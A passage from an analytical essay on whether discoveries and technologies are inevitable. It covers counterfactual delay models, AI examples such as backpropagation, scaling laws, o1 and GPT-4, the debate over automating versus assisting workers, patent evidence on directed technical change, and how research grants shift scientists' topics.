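Clancy then asks what would happen if the discoverer gave up. If there is a 2–3% chance each year that someone else publishes the idea, there is a 54–67% chance that it will still be missing after 20 years. If the yearly chance is 10%, that falls to 12%. He thinks the higher rate is more realistic for ideas that people can see are important, because such ideas attract more researchers. In one dataset, the most popular group of proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. The attention that important ideas attract probably explains why Potter, who studied only major inventions, found so many multiples.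 Clancy worries most about ideas whose importance becomes clear only later, since few people are looking for them.

Kelly draws a stronger conclusion from 1,546 cases of multiple discovery collected by the psychologist Dean Simonton. The numbers of discoveries with two, three, four or more finders followed a Poisson distribution, the pattern that chance produces when many people each have a small probability of success. Kelly concludes that the discoverers were close to interchangeable. But a Poisson distribution also includes ideas that nobody finds. If ideas have one finder each on average, 37% have none, 37% have exactly one, and 26% have two or more. A historian, who sees only the ideas that someone found, would count 42% of them as multiples. That is close to Potter's 38%, even though nobody finds 37% of the ideas in this example.

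Some inventions came very late. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) describes a later project in which Potter used Claude to estimate how early many inventions could have appeared. Most could not have come much sooner, but the stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete could have. The aeroplane counts as nearly on time, although the Wright brothers flew about 15 years after light enough engines made flight feasible. By that standard, deep learning's breakthrough would still have been nearly on time if it had come in 2027 instead of 2012.

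The best historical test comes from periods when researchers could not communicate. After 1914, scientific journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and Clancy reports that the titles of the two sides' papers became less alike with every year of the war. During the Cold War, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis spent 20 years asking colleagues about a problem that had stumped him, then learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on problems of that kind. Each side missed many of the other's results, but nobody has checked whether it missed the most important ones.

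A discovery can also fail to have any effect. Gregor Mendel published his work on inheritance in 1866, and few biologists took it up until three botanists reached similar results in 1900. His case appears on lists of multiples as evidence that discoveries are inevitable, but most biologists worked without it for 34 years. Merton doesn't regard repeated discoveries as wasted effort, because each one gives other scientists another chance to notice the finding.

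### Counterfactual delay

Researchers and funders need to estimate the counterfactual delay, which is how much later something would have happened if a given person, grant or rule had been absent. Suppose k other groups are working on an idea, and each finds it at a rate of h a year, independently of the rest. Their rates add up to k × h, so

expected delay without the discoverer = 1 / (k × h) years

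and the chance that none of them has found it after t years is e^(−k×h×t).

| Other groups (k) | Rate for each (h) | Expected delay | Chance nobody has found it after five years | Time saved by funding one more group from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 | 1 year | 0.7% | 2 months |
| 2 | 0.1 | 5 years | 37% | 20 months |
| 1 | 0.05 | 20 years | 78% | 10 years |

The last column is the relevant one for a funder deciding before anyone has found the idea. An extra group reduces the expected wait from 1/(k × h) to 1/((k + 1) × h), which is a small change in a crowded field and a very large one in a neglected field. The table gives only the time saved, so a funder also has to judge what the idea is worth, since it may be neglected because it is bad.

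Merton's warning about duplication follows from the same formula. Five groups with a rate of 0.2 each have a 95% chance of solving a problem within three years. If a funder supports only one of them for efficiency, the chance falls to 45%. Merton also thought that a scientific genius does the work of a considerable number of less talented scientists. In the formula, a genius has an unusually high h, but the delay without that person still depends on everyone else. The delay could be decades in a field where few others work and a few months in a crowded one.

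In practice, k and h are guesses, and two common mistakes make the delay look too short. One is to count groups as independent when they share a blind spot. If all five were taught that an idea is hopeless, k is closer to zero than to five. A thousand copies of one AI model may also amount to far fewer than a thousand independent researchers. The other is to average the rates instead of the delays. Suppose a funder thinks the others' combined rate is equally likely to be 1 or 0.05 a year. The average rate, 0.525, gives a delay of just under two years. But the expected delay is one year at the higher rate and 20 years at the lower, which averages to 10.5 years.

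### Backpropagation and scaling laws

Several people discovered backpropagation. Seppo Linnainmaa described the general technique in 1970 without applying it to neural networks. Paul Werbos proposed it for neural networks in his 1974 doctoral thesis, which few people noticed. In 1985 and 1986, David Parker, Yann LeCun, and the team of David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams all published versions. Because so many people found it at about the same time, the field would probably have lost no more than a year or two without Rumelhart's team. Werbos was about a decade ahead of them, but his thesis seems to have done little to speed the method's widespread use.

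Scaling laws are a less clear example. In December 2017, Joel Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu reported that errors in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition fell along a power law as training data increased. In January 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published scaling laws for language models that also covered compute. They cited Baidu's paper, so theirs was not an independent discovery.

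Baidu's results implied that developers should increase training data faster than model size, the opposite of Kaplan's recommendation. OpenAI followed Kaplan's recommendation when it built GPT-3 later in 2020, and much of the field copied it until Chinchilla scaling replaced it. Somebody was likely to find a power law around that time, but as with the nuclear formula, who used the result mattered more than who had it first. Because many labs followed one team's version, they spent two years building models that were too large for their training data.

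### Copying a breakthrough

Fast imitation is weaker evidence of inevitability than independent discovery, because imitators already know the result is possible. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this to the four-minute mile, since other labs put much more effort into repeating a breakthrough once one lab has made it.

AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, won an international contest by a wide margin in late 2020. Within seven months, a small academic team had come fairly close with RoseTTAFold, which scored 80.3% on a measure of accuracy in the contest's tests, against 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold used about half as much training compute. The academics did not have DeepMind's detailed design, which came out on the same day as their paper. But they knew the outline, including that the network used attention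 and predicted a structure directly from data on related proteins.

The leaders of that team had entered the same contest and come second, a long way behind. So they were probably the people best placed to find the method, but they hadn't found it before DeepMind showed that it worked. They needed seven months with that help, and would almost certainly have taken longer without it.

OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, is a more complicated case. It was the first widely available reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. Several other labs had their own within months. Epoch AI has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic took about two weeks, though o1 may have been finished for some time before OpenAI announced it. OpenAI had revealed that it used reinforcement learning and that o1 did better with more time to think, but it kept the rest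 of the training method secret.

On January 20, 2025, two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot, published reasoning models with very similar recipes. Both rewarded the model mainly for correct final answers, and neither used the more elaborate techniques that many outsiders suspected OpenAI of using, such as searching through a tree of possible reasoning steps. OpenAI's announcement of o1 can't fully explain the similarity, so the two companies seem to have found the simple recipe independently, even though they were copying OpenAI's broader idea. DeepSeek had also published work on reinforcement learning for mathematics seven months before o1. Without OpenAI, reasoning models would probably have arrived within about a year of when they did, a much shorter delay than seems likely for AlphaFold 2.

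When rivals keep working on a problem after a breakthrough, the time they take to copy it is usually a lower limit on how much later it would have come without the original discoverer, because seeing it done can only help them. This doesn't hold when rivals give up after being scooped, as Hadamard did. They may then never produce a copy, even if they were a month away from finishing.

### Was GPT-4 on schedule?

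In an example from AI, Barnett and colleagues infer from Nvidia's revenue that the compute needed to train a model at GPT-4's level became available only around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained GPT-4. They do not show the calculation, but a rough version is possible.

Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, according to outside estimates. Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2018, the V100, could do 125 trillion operations a second at best. At 30% of that speed, finishing the training in 100 days would have required about 62,000 chips. Nvidia's data-centre sales in the year to January 2019 were about $2.9 billion, enough for at most 290,000 such chips at $10,000 each. So a single buyer could have had enough compute by 2019 with a fifth of one year's output.

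No AI developer was anywhere near that. The supercomputer that Microsoft announced for OpenAI in May 2020 had 10,000 GPUs. If they were V100s, it would have needed about 20 months to train GPT-4. If better algorithms halve the compute required every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, someone using the methods of 2020 would also have needed eight times as much compute as OpenAI used in 2022. The compute for GPT-4 became available sometime between 2019 and 2022, depending on what "available" means, so the gap that Barnett and colleagues find so short could be anywhere from zero to three years.

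How long the Transformer could have been invented before it was depends on which prerequisite you count from. Google trained the larger version of the original model with about 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP. A lab with 32 of the best GPUs of early 2013 could have done that in about a week, so enough compute was available at least four years before the Transformer appeared. But the design also relied on attention, which dates from 2014, on shortcut connections between layers from 2015, and on a method of stabilising training from 2016. The Transformer came only a year after the last of these. That is consistent with Barnett and colleagues' view, but the same question arises about each ingredient, since somebody might have thought of the stabilising method in 2012, for example.

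A short gap between the first system and its rivals can also understate how much the first builder mattered. Google and Anthropic released models about as good as GPT-4 roughly a year after it came out, but by then they had seen both GPT-4 and ChatGPT's commercial success. Without OpenAI, models this good would probably have arrived more than a year later than GPT-4 did, though it's hard to see how the delay could have been a decade.

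### Larger experiments make good ideas easier to notice

The delay formula uses a constant rate of discovery, but in AI the rate may rise as compute grows. Forethought argues that it does for scale-dependent improvements such as the Transformer.

A researcher might invent the Transformer but build it so badly that it wastes nine-tenths of its compute. By the estimate Forethought uses, a good Transformer is about six times as efficient as an LSTM in an experiment of 10^15 FLOP. The bad one is therefore only 0.6 times as efficient, and the researcher will probably drop the idea. At 10^17 FLOP, a good Transformer is 28 times as efficient as an LSTM, so even the bad one is 2.8 times as efficient. With the compute of 2026, finding the idea no longer takes much skill or luck because, Forethought suggests, even an awful version might be 100 times better than an LSTM instead of 1,000 times better.

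The delay can be much shorter if other groups' combined rate of discovery rises over time. At a constant rate of 0.05 a year, they would need almost 14 years to have an even chance of finding the idea. If the rate started at 0.05 and doubled every year, they would need 3.4 years.

Forethought concludes that attempts to leave such improvements undiscovered would probably fail while compute keeps growing. A late discovery would also have a more sudden effect, because developers would get the benefit all at once and at a larger scale. An idea that would cut the compute needed by a factor of three today might cut it by a factor of 100 by the time someone finds it.

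The argument seems right for ideas that many people are likely to try, even casually. It is weaker for ideas that only a few organisations can afford to test at scale. In the delay formula, growing compute raises h but can lower k. If only four companies can afford the decisive test and all four have committed to similar designs, the delay could be much longer than Forethought's example suggests.

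### Do different models become alike inside?

Barnett and colleagues expect technologies to appear at about the same time and in about the same form no matter who develops them. If different teams' networks end up working the same way internally, it would matter less which team builds one first.

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues at MIT proposed a similar idea, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They suggested that as networks become larger and more capable, their representations (the lists of numbers they compute internally for a given input) come to resemble a single shared model of the world, even if one network learned from pictures and another from text. A network that has to do many tasks well has fewer workable ways to represent the world than one that does a single task.

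To test this, they took about a thousand pictures with captions. For each picture, they listed the ten others that a vision model represented most similarly, then did the same for the captions with a language model and counted how many entries the two lists shared. More capable language models agreed more with the vision model. The highest score was about 0.16, which means the lists shared an average of 1.6 entries out of ten. Chance would give about 0.1 entries, so the models had something in common, but they still disagreed about most of the list.

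In 2025, Rishi Jha and colleagues at Cornell found evidence for the hypothesis in text models. They developed a way to translate one model's representations into another's without any examples of the same text encoded by both. This would be very difficult if the two models organised their representations in unrelated ways.

Other researchers have since found problems with the measurements. In 2026 Fabian Gröger and colleagues showed that common similarity scores rise with the size of the networks even when the networks share nothing. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, although models still tended to agree about which items are close neighbours. Sophia Koepke and colleagues, also in 2026, repeated the comparison of pictures and text with millions of items instead of about a thousand, and the agreement fell sharply. The remaining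 agreement was mostly coarse. For instance, two models might both put dogs near other dogs without agreeing on which dogs are most alike. Capable models probably learn some of the same broad structure, but there is little evidence that their internal representations are becoming the same.

In 2025 Akarsh Kumar and colleagues showed that networks with nearly identical outputs can have very different internal organisation. They studied small networks that each draw a single picture, such as a skull. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where users had gradually bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked. The team then used standard training to make other networks draw the same pictures. Changing one weight in a bred network could alter a meaningful feature, such as how far the skull's mouth opened, while similar changes in the trained networks tended to distort the whole picture. This difference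 matters to anyone who hopes to inspect or correct a model, although these networks are tiny and unusual, so language models may behave differently.

### What equal performance leaves open

Kelly believes strongly that technologies are inevitable, but not the forms they take. He counts 23 inventors of incandescent bulbs before Edison and thinks the electric light was bound to come, but their bulbs differed in the shape of the filament, the materials and the strength of the current. Reasoning models also differed in form. DeepSeek's R1 roughly matched o1 in mathematics, but competition to reach that level of performance didn't determine how much of the reasoning users saw or whether the weights were published. OpenAI showed users only a summary of o1's reasoning and kept the model on its own computers. DeepSeek showed R1's reasoning in full and published the weights, so anyone with enough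 hardware could run the model, study it or remove its safeguards.

They can also last, because later developers often copy more than they need to. The labs that followed OpenAI's advice on model size could have tested Baidu's alternative but mostly didn't. So for someone who cares about the form of AI systems, publishing a good, well-tested version of an idea may have more effect than the one-year delay in the table suggests, even if five other groups are about to find the same idea.

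## How profit and rivalry narrow the choices

A lab can shape what its rivals copy by publishing a good version of an idea, but the rivals will drop that version if another brings them much more money or power. Barnett and colleagues think this will happen to AI that helps people do their jobs. They argue that competition leaves no real choice between tools that assist workers and agents that replace them. They compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, where barriers "will only delay the inevitable".

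Their argument has three steps:

1. People manage to hold back a technology only when something else does the job about as well for nearly the same price.
2. If a technology offers a quick and very large advantage that nothing else provides, someone will develop it whatever the rules say.
3. AI that replaces workers will have this kind of advantage over AI that assists them.

Barnett and colleagues illustrate the last step with cleaning. A vacuum helps a person clean faster, but someone still has to be in the room, whereas a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. They accept that AI will mostly assist people while its abilities are limited, and that governments may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use.

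Their company, Mechanize, stands to profit from what they call inevitable, and the essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs there. This gives them a reason to want engineers to believe that turning down the job would change nothing, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

### Nuclear power, cloning and encryption

Barnett and colleagues say the United States could nearly give up on nuclear power because it had coal, oil, gas and hydroelectricity. The contrast between France and Germany supports this. France gets about two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear power, while Germany closed its last three reactors in 2023, and these neighbouring economic rivals both stayed rich. So people can have a great deal of choice where a good substitute exists, and someone who wants to hold back a technology can start by improving a substitute for it.

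Nuclear weapons are their main example of a technology without a substitute. Several countries built them despite international efforts to stop them, but far fewer than people once expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Today nine do, although many others could build them. South Africa made six and took them apart. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. Rivalry may have made the bomb almost impossible to prevent, but it left much undecided about which countries have it, how many warheads they keep and what they do with them.

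Barnett and colleagues could reply that countries such as Japan and West Germany had a substitute for nuclear weapons, because the United States promised to defend them. That is probably right, but people created this substitute deliberately, partly to stop allies from wanting their own bombs.

Human cloning is weak evidence for either side. Nobody is known to have cloned a human, but Barnett and colleagues argue that this isn't a counterexample, because cloning would take decades to give anyone a competitive advantage and has been feasible for only about a generation. The point about slow returns is fair, since a cloned genius would still need 20 years to grow up. But it's doubtful that human cloning is feasible even now. In 2018, Chinese researchers announced the first monkeys cloned by the method that had produced Dolly the sheep, with two surviving infants from about 80 embryos.

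In the 1990s the US government classified strong encryption as a munition and promoted the Clipper Chip, which would have let officials decode private calls. Barnett and colleagues note that these efforts collapsed within five years as encryption software spread over the internet. They also say the government prosecuted developers, but it investigated the best-known one, Phil Zimmermann, for three years without charging him.

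Even this failed policy affected the technology. American companies made deliberately weakened encryption for export, and many web servers still accepted it in 2015, when researchers showed that attackers could exploit it. Encryption is also unusually hard to contain because anyone can copy it for free and run it on an ordinary computer. An AI model is nearly as hard to contain once someone has published its weights, though a large one needs expensive hardware to run. Training a new frontier model is easier to contain because it takes huge numbers of chips from very few manufacturers.

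### What would count against the thesis

Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism* is the most detailed reply. Its title compares the Mechanize view to the belief that God has already decided who will be saved. Drago has a commercial interest too, because he co-founded Workshop Labs, which sells the alternative, AI models developed for individual users.

Drago objects that Barnett and colleagues switch between two claims. At first they write that technologies appear almost as soon as their prerequisites exist, but later they say this only of technologies with an overwhelming advantage. If people judge the advantage after seeing what happened, he argues, nothing can count as evidence against the claim, because they can always say that a technology nobody built lacked an overwhelming advantage.

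He gives examples of societies that had an idea and didn't use it. The Aztecs put wheels on toys but had no wheeled vehicles. The ancient Greeks built a geared astronomical calculator, and nobody matched its complexity for well over a thousand years. A determinist can answer that carts and complex gears came eventually, but we can predict very little from that claim if it has no time limit.

The objection works against the broad claim. The narrow one is testable if someone sets the terms in advance:

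- They estimate the advantage before anyone has developed the technology.
- They check that no substitute comes close, and that several rivals have the means to build it.
- They set a deadline, such as 20 years.

If the technology passed these checks but nobody had built it by the deadline, that would count against Barnett and colleagues. Their prediction about jobs is easier to test. Suppose AI agents could do a job for half the cost of workers with AI assistants, and with no more mistakes. The prediction would fail for that job if firms in several competing countries still preferred the workers ten years later, but not if only a single protected industry did.

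Drago also cites the AI industry as evidence that people can make a technology arrive sooner. OpenAI started as a nonprofit funded by donors who expected no return, and Google published the Transformer when keeping it secret might have been more profitable. He thinks choices like these brought general AI decades closer. They probably did speed up progress, but the evidence in the previous section suggests that without OpenAI, models like GPT-4 would have come at most a few years later.

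Someone who thinks an outcome is inevitable can also care how it comes about. Keller, in *Water Above the Ocean*, largely agrees with technological determinism but compares AI to the end of the British Empire. In Keller's view, the colonies were always going to become independent. But Canada did so slowly and peacefully, while in India the process displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. Similarly, faster automation would leave people less time to prepare, even if the same automation was going to happen eventually.

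### When rivals force a choice

Allan Dafoe, who leads frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, published a more careful account of competition in 2015, when he was an academic. In a 2025 interview on the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he answered the old saying that technology only opens a door by arguing that "it's military economic competition that forces us through". Many groups can ignore a new technology, but if one gains an advantage by using it, the others eventually have to adopt it or lose resources to that group. This can happen even if every group would have preferred that nobody used it.

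Dafoe wanted to reconcile two ways of studying technology. Researchers who look closely at how an invention such as the bicycle developed find competing designs, dead ends and no sign that the final design was inevitable. Those who look across centuries see steady trends, such as faster transport and taller buildings. Both can be right if people choose freely among many designs while competition gradually removes the choices that leave a group much weaker.

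How quickly that happens depends on the size of the advantage. If a technology lets one country's economy grow by 3% a year while its rival's grows by 2%, the first economy doubles in size relative to the second in about 70 years. If the technology adds ten percentage points instead of one, the doubling takes about seven years. A country can tolerate the smaller disadvantage for a generation, but probably not the larger one.

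It also depends on how much the groups threaten one another. Japanese armies used guns widely in the wars of the late 1500s. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, who unified the country and restricted foreign contact, gun-making declined and the technology hardly changed for two centuries. Historians disagree about how far this was deliberate. When American warships arrived in 1853, Japan's rulers began buying and building modern weapons almost at once.

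The third condition is weak coordination. If each rival has a 90% chance of keeping a promise to hold back, and they decide independently, the chance that all of them keep it is 81% with two rivals, 59% with five and only 12% with 20. Real decisions aren't independent, because one rival's defection makes the others more likely to defect, while good monitoring can make them all more reliable. Still, a handful of frontier labs should find it much easier to agree on a limit than thousands of companies deciding whether to replace staff with AI.

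Milner and Solstad, two political scientists, tested the part of this account about rivalry between countries. They found that over the past 200 years, states adopted new technologies faster when power was spread among more countries. They think leaders did more to speed up adoption because they feared attack or coercion by other states. This fits Dafoe's account, but there is only one history of great-power politics to study, so other changes over the same two centuries could explain some of the pattern. The study is also about countries adopting technology, mostly from abroad, rather than inventing it.

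Dafoe thinks people often exaggerate path dependence in technology, but he also believes a lot depends on who is involved at critical moments, and he moved to DeepMind partly to advise its leaders. An extreme example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 received a computer warning of five incoming American missiles and correctly judged it to be false. Rivalry had long ensured that both superpowers had nuclear weapons, but one person's judgement may have affected whether they used them.

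### How profit directs invention

Military rivalry mostly explains why countries adopt powerful technologies. To explain which inventions companies pursue, economists use the theory of directed technical change, in which prices, market size and past research decide what gets improved. Daron Acemoglu of MIT developed much of it. In his standard model, inventors can make machines for either of two inputs, such as two kinds of worker, and compare the profits:

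V(A) / V(B) = (p(A) / p(B))^(1/β) × (N(A) / N(B))

V is the profit from inventing for workers of type A or B, p is the price of the goods they make, and N is the number of workers. Labour's share of income in the model is β, which lies between 0 and 1.

The price term favours inventions for scarce workers, because the goods they make are expensive. The other term favours inventions for plentiful workers, because more workers can use them. Suppose β is 0.5 and there are twice as many A workers as B workers. If A's goods sell for 20% less than B's, inventing for A is 1.28 times as profitable as inventing for B (0.8² × 2), so the market-size effect is larger. If they sell for 40% less, inventing for A is only 0.72 times as profitable, so the price effect is larger. How far the price falls depends on how readily buyers switch between the two kinds of goods.

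Past research is a third influence. A company with hundreds of engine patents has the staff, equipment and customers to profit from another, but it would have to start almost from nothing to develop an electric motor.

### Clean and dirty car patents

Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016), in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, measured these influences in the car industry. They counted patents for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean, and those for internal combustion engines as dirty. To leave out trivial inventions, they used only those patented in all three of the United States, Europe and Japan. This left 6,419 clean and 18,652 dirty patents from 1978 to 2005.

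Growing concern about the climate could affect both fuel prices and patenting, so simply comparing the two over time would be misleading. The team instead relied on differences in how countries tax fuel and in which markets car companies depend on. They calculated a separate fuel price for each of 3,412 firms and individual inventors, weighting national prices by where each had filed patents before 1986 and by the size of each country's economy. A rise in American fuel taxes therefore counted for more at a company that had filed most of its patents there. They then looked at how each firm's patenting changed from 1986 to 2005, after removing whatever affected all firms in a given year.

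| A 1% increase in | Change in clean patents | Change in dirty patents |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel price | +0.97% | −0.57% |
| The firm's own past clean patents | +0.31% | No clear effect |
| The firm's own past dirty patents | +0.14% | +0.56% |
| Other firms' clean patents where its inventors work | +0.27% | −0.09% |
| Other firms' dirty patents where its inventors work | −0.17% | +0.15% |

A 10% rise in fuel prices was associated with about 10% more clean patents and nearly 6% fewer dirty ones. Firms also tended to continue with whatever they and their neighbours had been doing. Government research subsidies had no detectable effect on clean patents, but they were associated with more patents for fuel-efficient engines, which received most of the money.

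The effect of a firm's own history is more reliable than the effect of fuel prices. It appeared with all three of the team's main statistical methods. With one alternative to the team's preferred method, the effect of fuel prices on clean patents fell from 0.97 to 0.19 and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. With another, it disappeared when the team used only data from 1991 onward. The team has reasons for its preference, but I trust the direction of the fuel-price effect more than its size.

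The estimates also show roughly how long an early lead lasts. If every firm's stock of clean patents were 10% larger, the table implies about 6% more new clean patents (0.31 + 0.27 = 0.58% for each 1%), which isn't enough to keep the stock 10% larger. Under the team's assumption that old patents lose 20% of their value each year, about half of the lead would disappear in eight years. For dirty patents the figures add up to 0.71, so losing half of the lead would take about 12 years. On these estimates, past research slows a change of direction but doesn't prevent one. However, one of the team's alternative methods gives a total above one for dirty patents, which would make a lead grow instead of fade, so the data don't settle whether the industry was locked in or just very slow to change.

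Aghion and colleagues then simulated the future from 2005. With fuel prices unchanged, the stock of clean knowledge overtook the dirty stock only well after 2030. A permanent 40% increase in fuel prices brought this forward to 2020. The same increase had much less effect when they removed the influence of past patents from the simulation, because new clean inventions no longer led to more of them. The inertia that makes an industry hard to redirect therefore also strengthens a policy's effect once the industry has begun to change.

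### Replacing workers or helping them

The theory suggests that the balance between replacing workers and helping them also depends on prices, the number of buyers and past research. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a worker costs $40 an hour and can complete four tasks an hour with an AI assistant that costs $1 per task. Each task then costs $11. An AI agent working alone costs $3 per task but makes a serious mistake 5% of the time, which the worker would have caught. The agent is cheaper if a mistake costs less than $160:

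$3 + 5% × $160 = $11

If a tax cut makes the worker 20% cheaper, that limit falls to $120, and people keep some tasks. But if better training reduces the agent's error rate to 1%, the limit rises to $800, or to $600 with the tax cut. Tax policy can keep people in some jobs for longer, but in this example a modest improvement in reliability matters much more. Barnett and colleagues' long-run argument relies on agents continuing to improve in this way.

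Drago expects demand to push in the other direction. People who fear losing their jobs will pay for AI that keeps them competitive, he argues, and they far outnumber the companies buying automation. More customers would mean faster feedback, so these tools could improve more quickly. He suggests models trained on one person's knowledge and designed to serve only that person's interests, cheaper ways to run AI outside large companies, and very powerful systems for narrow tasks. He also warns that the opportunity may not last, because people who have already lost their income can't buy these tools.

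This plan's weak point is that employers usually make the decision. Even if a worker badly wants a better assistant, the employer will still compare the worker using that assistant with an agent working alone. When Drago wrote in 2025, agents were unreliable, so he could fairly describe assistance as more useful than automation. Agents can now handle much longer tasks, so the period he hoped to use may be shorter than he expected.

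In an earlier article that Drago quotes, Barnett himself guessed that wages had about a one in three chance of falling below subsistence level within 20 years. He expects people to have other income, such as investments and welfare payments, but admits that they could lose their wealth.

### The case for pro-worker AI

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, argue that companies will invest too little in AI that makes human skills more valuable. They blame the incentives of firms and developers, path dependence and an ideology that favours automation. Their framework has five categories of technology:

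- labour-augmenting, which makes workers more productive at what they already do
- capital-augmenting, which makes machines more productive
- automating, which lets machines take over people's tasks
- expertise-levelling, which lets less skilled people do what used to require an expert
- new task-creating, which produces work that calls for new human expertise

Only AI that creates new tasks is unambiguously good for workers, according to Acemoglu and colleagues. It is easily confused with AI that levels expertise, which narrows the gap between beginners and experienced staff. In a study of more than 5,000 customer-support staff, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by about 15%. It helped beginners most and the best staff hardly at all. That is good for beginners in the short run, but it also gives employers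 less reason to pay for experience.

Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist, made a related argument in his 2022 essay *The Turing Trap*. He thinks researchers who try to match human abilities, companies that try to cut labour costs, and governments that tax wages more heavily than capital all push AI too far towards imitating people. Workers who are easy to replace then lose bargaining power, and with it the political influence they would need to change these incentives. That would be a kind of lock-in, although the obstacle would be political rather than technical.

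Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at more than 25% and software and equipment at about 5%. Tax reform is one of the nine policy directions in the 2026 paper. The others include targeted investment in health care and education, stronger antitrust enforcement and intellectual property rights for workers' expertise.

The economist Joshua Gans complains that, even after reading the paper, he doesn't know what pro-worker AI is. AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), from a think tank that favours free markets, adds that officials cannot predict a technology's effect on jobs, which depends on millions of business decisions. This is a serious problem. An official in 1980 would have struggled to say whether the spreadsheet was pro-worker, because it would take over much of the work of bookkeeping clerks but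 also make financial analysis so cheap that companies hired many more analysts.

These objections are much stronger against some policies than others. An agency that pays only for pro-worker products has to predict which products will qualify, and companies will learn to describe everything they sell as pro-worker. A government that taxes labour and software more equally doesn't have to make predictions about particular products, because it only removes the tax incentive to automate work that software does no better than people.

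AI is also harder to direct through research than car technology is. Improving a petrol engine does little for electric motors, so the patent study could treat the two as separate lines of invention. But the same language model can suggest a reply to a support worker or send the reply itself, and work that makes it a more reliable assistant usually makes it a more reliable replacement for the worker too. A funder who wants to favour assistance will therefore probably have more influence over the products built around models than over the models themselves.

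### What companies build and buy

According to MIT Sloan, much of today's corporate use of AI aims at automation, meaning the same tasks done faster, more cheaply or with fewer people. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that when businesses connected Claude to their own software, 77% of the use involved handing over a task with little further involvement. In the ordinary chat app, where people decide for themselves how to work with the model, the share was about half. It had been rising, but fell back to 45% by November 2025. These figures cover one company's customers and predate the current generation of agents. They suggest that how AI is used depends partly on who buys it, since businesses used the same models to replace steps in a process much more often than individuals did.

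Developers don't seem to be guided only by what workers want. In 2025 Yijia Shao and colleagues at Stanford asked 1,500 American workers which of their tasks they would like AI to take over. When the researchers matched these tasks to the products of start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator, about 41% of the matches between a company and a task involved tasks that workers had little wish to automate. Acemoglu and colleagues would expect this, since employers rather than workers usually pay for such products.

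AI also shows early signs of affecting jobs. Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in 2025 that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work. The fall was concentrated in jobs where people mostly used AI to automate tasks. Higher interest rates and earlier over-hiring by technology companies may explain part of it, though the team found a similar pattern outside the technology industry.

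Automation need not spread at the same speed everywhere, because some sectors face more competition than others. A software company with foreign rivals can't ignore a tool that halves its costs, and a developer that refuses to sell such a tool will probably lose the customer to another developer. Public schools and hospitals face much less of this pressure, and governments pay for a large part of what they buy. If several large school systems agreed to buy only software that supports teachers, they would create a dependable market for it, and their schools wouldn't go bankrupt if other countries chose differently.

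## What research grants can move

School systems can influence AI through what they buy. Research agencies and charities try to influence it earlier, by paying scientists to study particular topics. Their success depends first on how willing scientists are to change what they study.

### The price of a new topic

The best measurement comes from medicine. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used records from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest funder of biomedical research in the world. Most NIH grants go to projects that scientists propose themselves. But the agency also sets aside $2–3 million at a time for a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children, and invites applications. Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard Business School, used these calls to work out a price for changing direction:

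1. He compared the text of each call with each scientist's earlier papers and scored how similar they were, giving more weight to rare topics that appeared in both.
2. He estimated how much more often scientists applied when a call was closer to their past work, and how much more often when it offered more money. He allowed for the number of likely competitors, because a larger pot also attracts more rivals.
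3. He compared the two effects. If a call slightly further from someone's past work has to offer four times as much money to be equally attractive, then that is the price of the extra distance.

Myers found that getting a scientist to move their research by one standard deviation takes roughly four times the funding. An early abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), gives the cost as an extra $1 million a year, which implies a starting level of about $330,000. The move is small. In an appendix to *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers imagines a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys would be a close next project, and working on a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV would be about one standard deviation further away.

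According to *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (Myers, 2019), scientists would expect about $4 million to change what they study by 30%, much more than any common NIH grant. Calls for proposals on a specific topic therefore mostly attract scientists whose work was already close to it. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity to the topic had roughly 100 times as much effect on the decision to apply as being at the 80th percentile.

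Myers also compared the later papers of grant winners with those of applicants whose proposals were equally good but went unfunded because of unrelated budget limits. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to the topic of the call, but both effects faded after four to five years. The targeted calls may still be worth the extra cost, because they seem to have attracted more productive scientists.

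NIH staff told Myers that they use these calls to fill gaps in what they fund. Scientists may have avoided some of those topics because they thought them unpromising, so some of the measured price may be extra money they would want even if switching were easy.

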